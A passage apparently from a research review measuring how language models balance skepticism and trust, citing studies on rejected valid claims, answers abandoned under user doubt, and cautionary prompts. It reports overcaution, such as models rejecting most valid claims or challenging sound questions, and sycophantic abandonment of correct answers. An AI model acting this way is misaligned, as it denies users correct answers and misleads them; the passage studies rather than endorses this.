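| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 100 | 96.7 → 27.3 | 75.2 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40 | 96 | 81.6 → 20.7 | 75.8 | 5.4 |

Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims and 96% of the invalid ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. With the same ability to tell them apart but a threshold that favored neither answer, it could have judged about 77% of each kind correctly. Its low threshold for objecting therefore explains much of its trouble with valid claims, but the GPT models were also better at telling valid claims from invalid ones.

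The sample is small, and its exact size is unclear. Chang gives the number of valid claims as 50 but elsewhere lists only 50 simple scenarios for valid and invalid claims combined. The two Claude models are also several generations old. Chang suspects that safety training taught them to treat refusal as the safe choice, but acknowledges that their behaviour alone can't establish this.

More surprisingly, the two models that rejected the most valid claims also abandoned about three-quarters of their right answers when a user expressed doubt. A model can evidently be too skeptical of claims in a scenario and too trusting of a user who questions its answer. GPT-5.2 was much more selective, correcting wrong answers at five times the rate at which it abandoned right ones. It still lost accuracy because 87.8% of its first answers were right, so the correction rate had to be about seven times the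 abandonment rate to break even.

Chang reports another kind of excessive caution in counterfactual questions, where GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. This finding is harder to interpret because the benchmark labels two almost identical examples differently. In one of the published failures, a machine beeped after Bob pressed a button, with no mechanism given, and GPT-5.2 answered that whether it would have beeped anyway was conditional on other possible triggers. In the other example, about Alice and a light, the benchmark gives "conditional" as the correct label.

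### Doubt by instruction

A developer can also make a model more skeptical without training, by adding an instruction to the prompt. This sometimes works well, but it sometimes makes the model object indiscriminately.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, had three copies of a model debate questions of fact, common sense and morality. Some or all of the copies were first given a false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three copies had been given the false passage and the copies voted on the answer, the warning clearly improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points. When only one copy had been given the passage, the warning helped mainly where the other two didn't already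 outvote that copy.

With a true passage or no passage, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. But each test had fewer than 200 questions, too few to detect a drop in accuracy as small as the one caused by the warning Sun and colleagues tried on MIST.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, got a much worse result in a small pilot whose hypotheses and design were fixed in advance. Wagner tested Llama-3.1-8B on 120 questions with a false premise and 120 without one, all from CREPE, a collection of questions by Reddit users. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. Wagner then told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

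| Use of the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B, false premises challenged | Llama-3.1-8B, sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B, false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B, sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| On a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| On the 35% a probe finds most suspect | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

With the instruction on every question, d′ was about 0.5 for Llama and slightly below zero for Qwen. The models had become far more likely to object but barely distinguished questions with false premises from sound ones. One model objected to a sound question by falsely claiming that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". About a quarter of all CREPE questions have a false premise, and at that rate about 70% of Llama's challenges would be mistaken.

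The probe in the last row is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Wagner trained it on other CREPE questions and used it to decide which questions should get the instruction. This raised d′ to about 0.9 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, so the models' internal activity contained useful information that they didn't use when given the instruction alone. But that information was limited, and even with the probe the models missed more than half of the false premises.

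Several differences could explain why the warning worked so much better in the debates. There, it concerned a separate passage, so a model that distrusted the passage could still answer the question from its own knowledge. In Wagner's pilot, the doubtful material was part of the question, and a model that objected did not answer it. The two studies also scored needless doubt differently. Wagner counted every objection to a sound question against the model, while a debating model that distrusted a true passage lost nothing if it still answered correctly. Finally, two of the three debating models had at least 70 billion parameters, while Wagner's had 7 and 8 billion.

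Model strength probably matters, because Handler and colleagues' cautious prompt also invited models to withhold an answer but did much less harm. It cut the average rate of choosing invalid exam options from about 70% to 48%. On questions with a right option, four of the five models lost only about one point of accuracy on average. The fifth, Grok 3, lost noticeably more, but its error rate on questions without one also fell the most.

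The tradeoff appears in other tasks too. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether models can tell when missing information justifies the answer "no". For example, a name's absence from a guest list shows that the person wasn't invited only if the list is complete. Telling models to abstain when unsure reduced unjustified "no" answers but increased unjustified "unknown" answers.

Added text can also make a model less likely to object without improving its judgement. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models to judge proposed answers to questions about images. Adding a plausible explanation reduced the average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right ones. The models objected less readily, but there was no clear change in their average d′, a measure of how well they told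 right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which would have hidden most of the lost error detection. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern more weakly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly more likely to reject wrong answers. Instructions to be cautious helped only to a limited extent, which varied by model.
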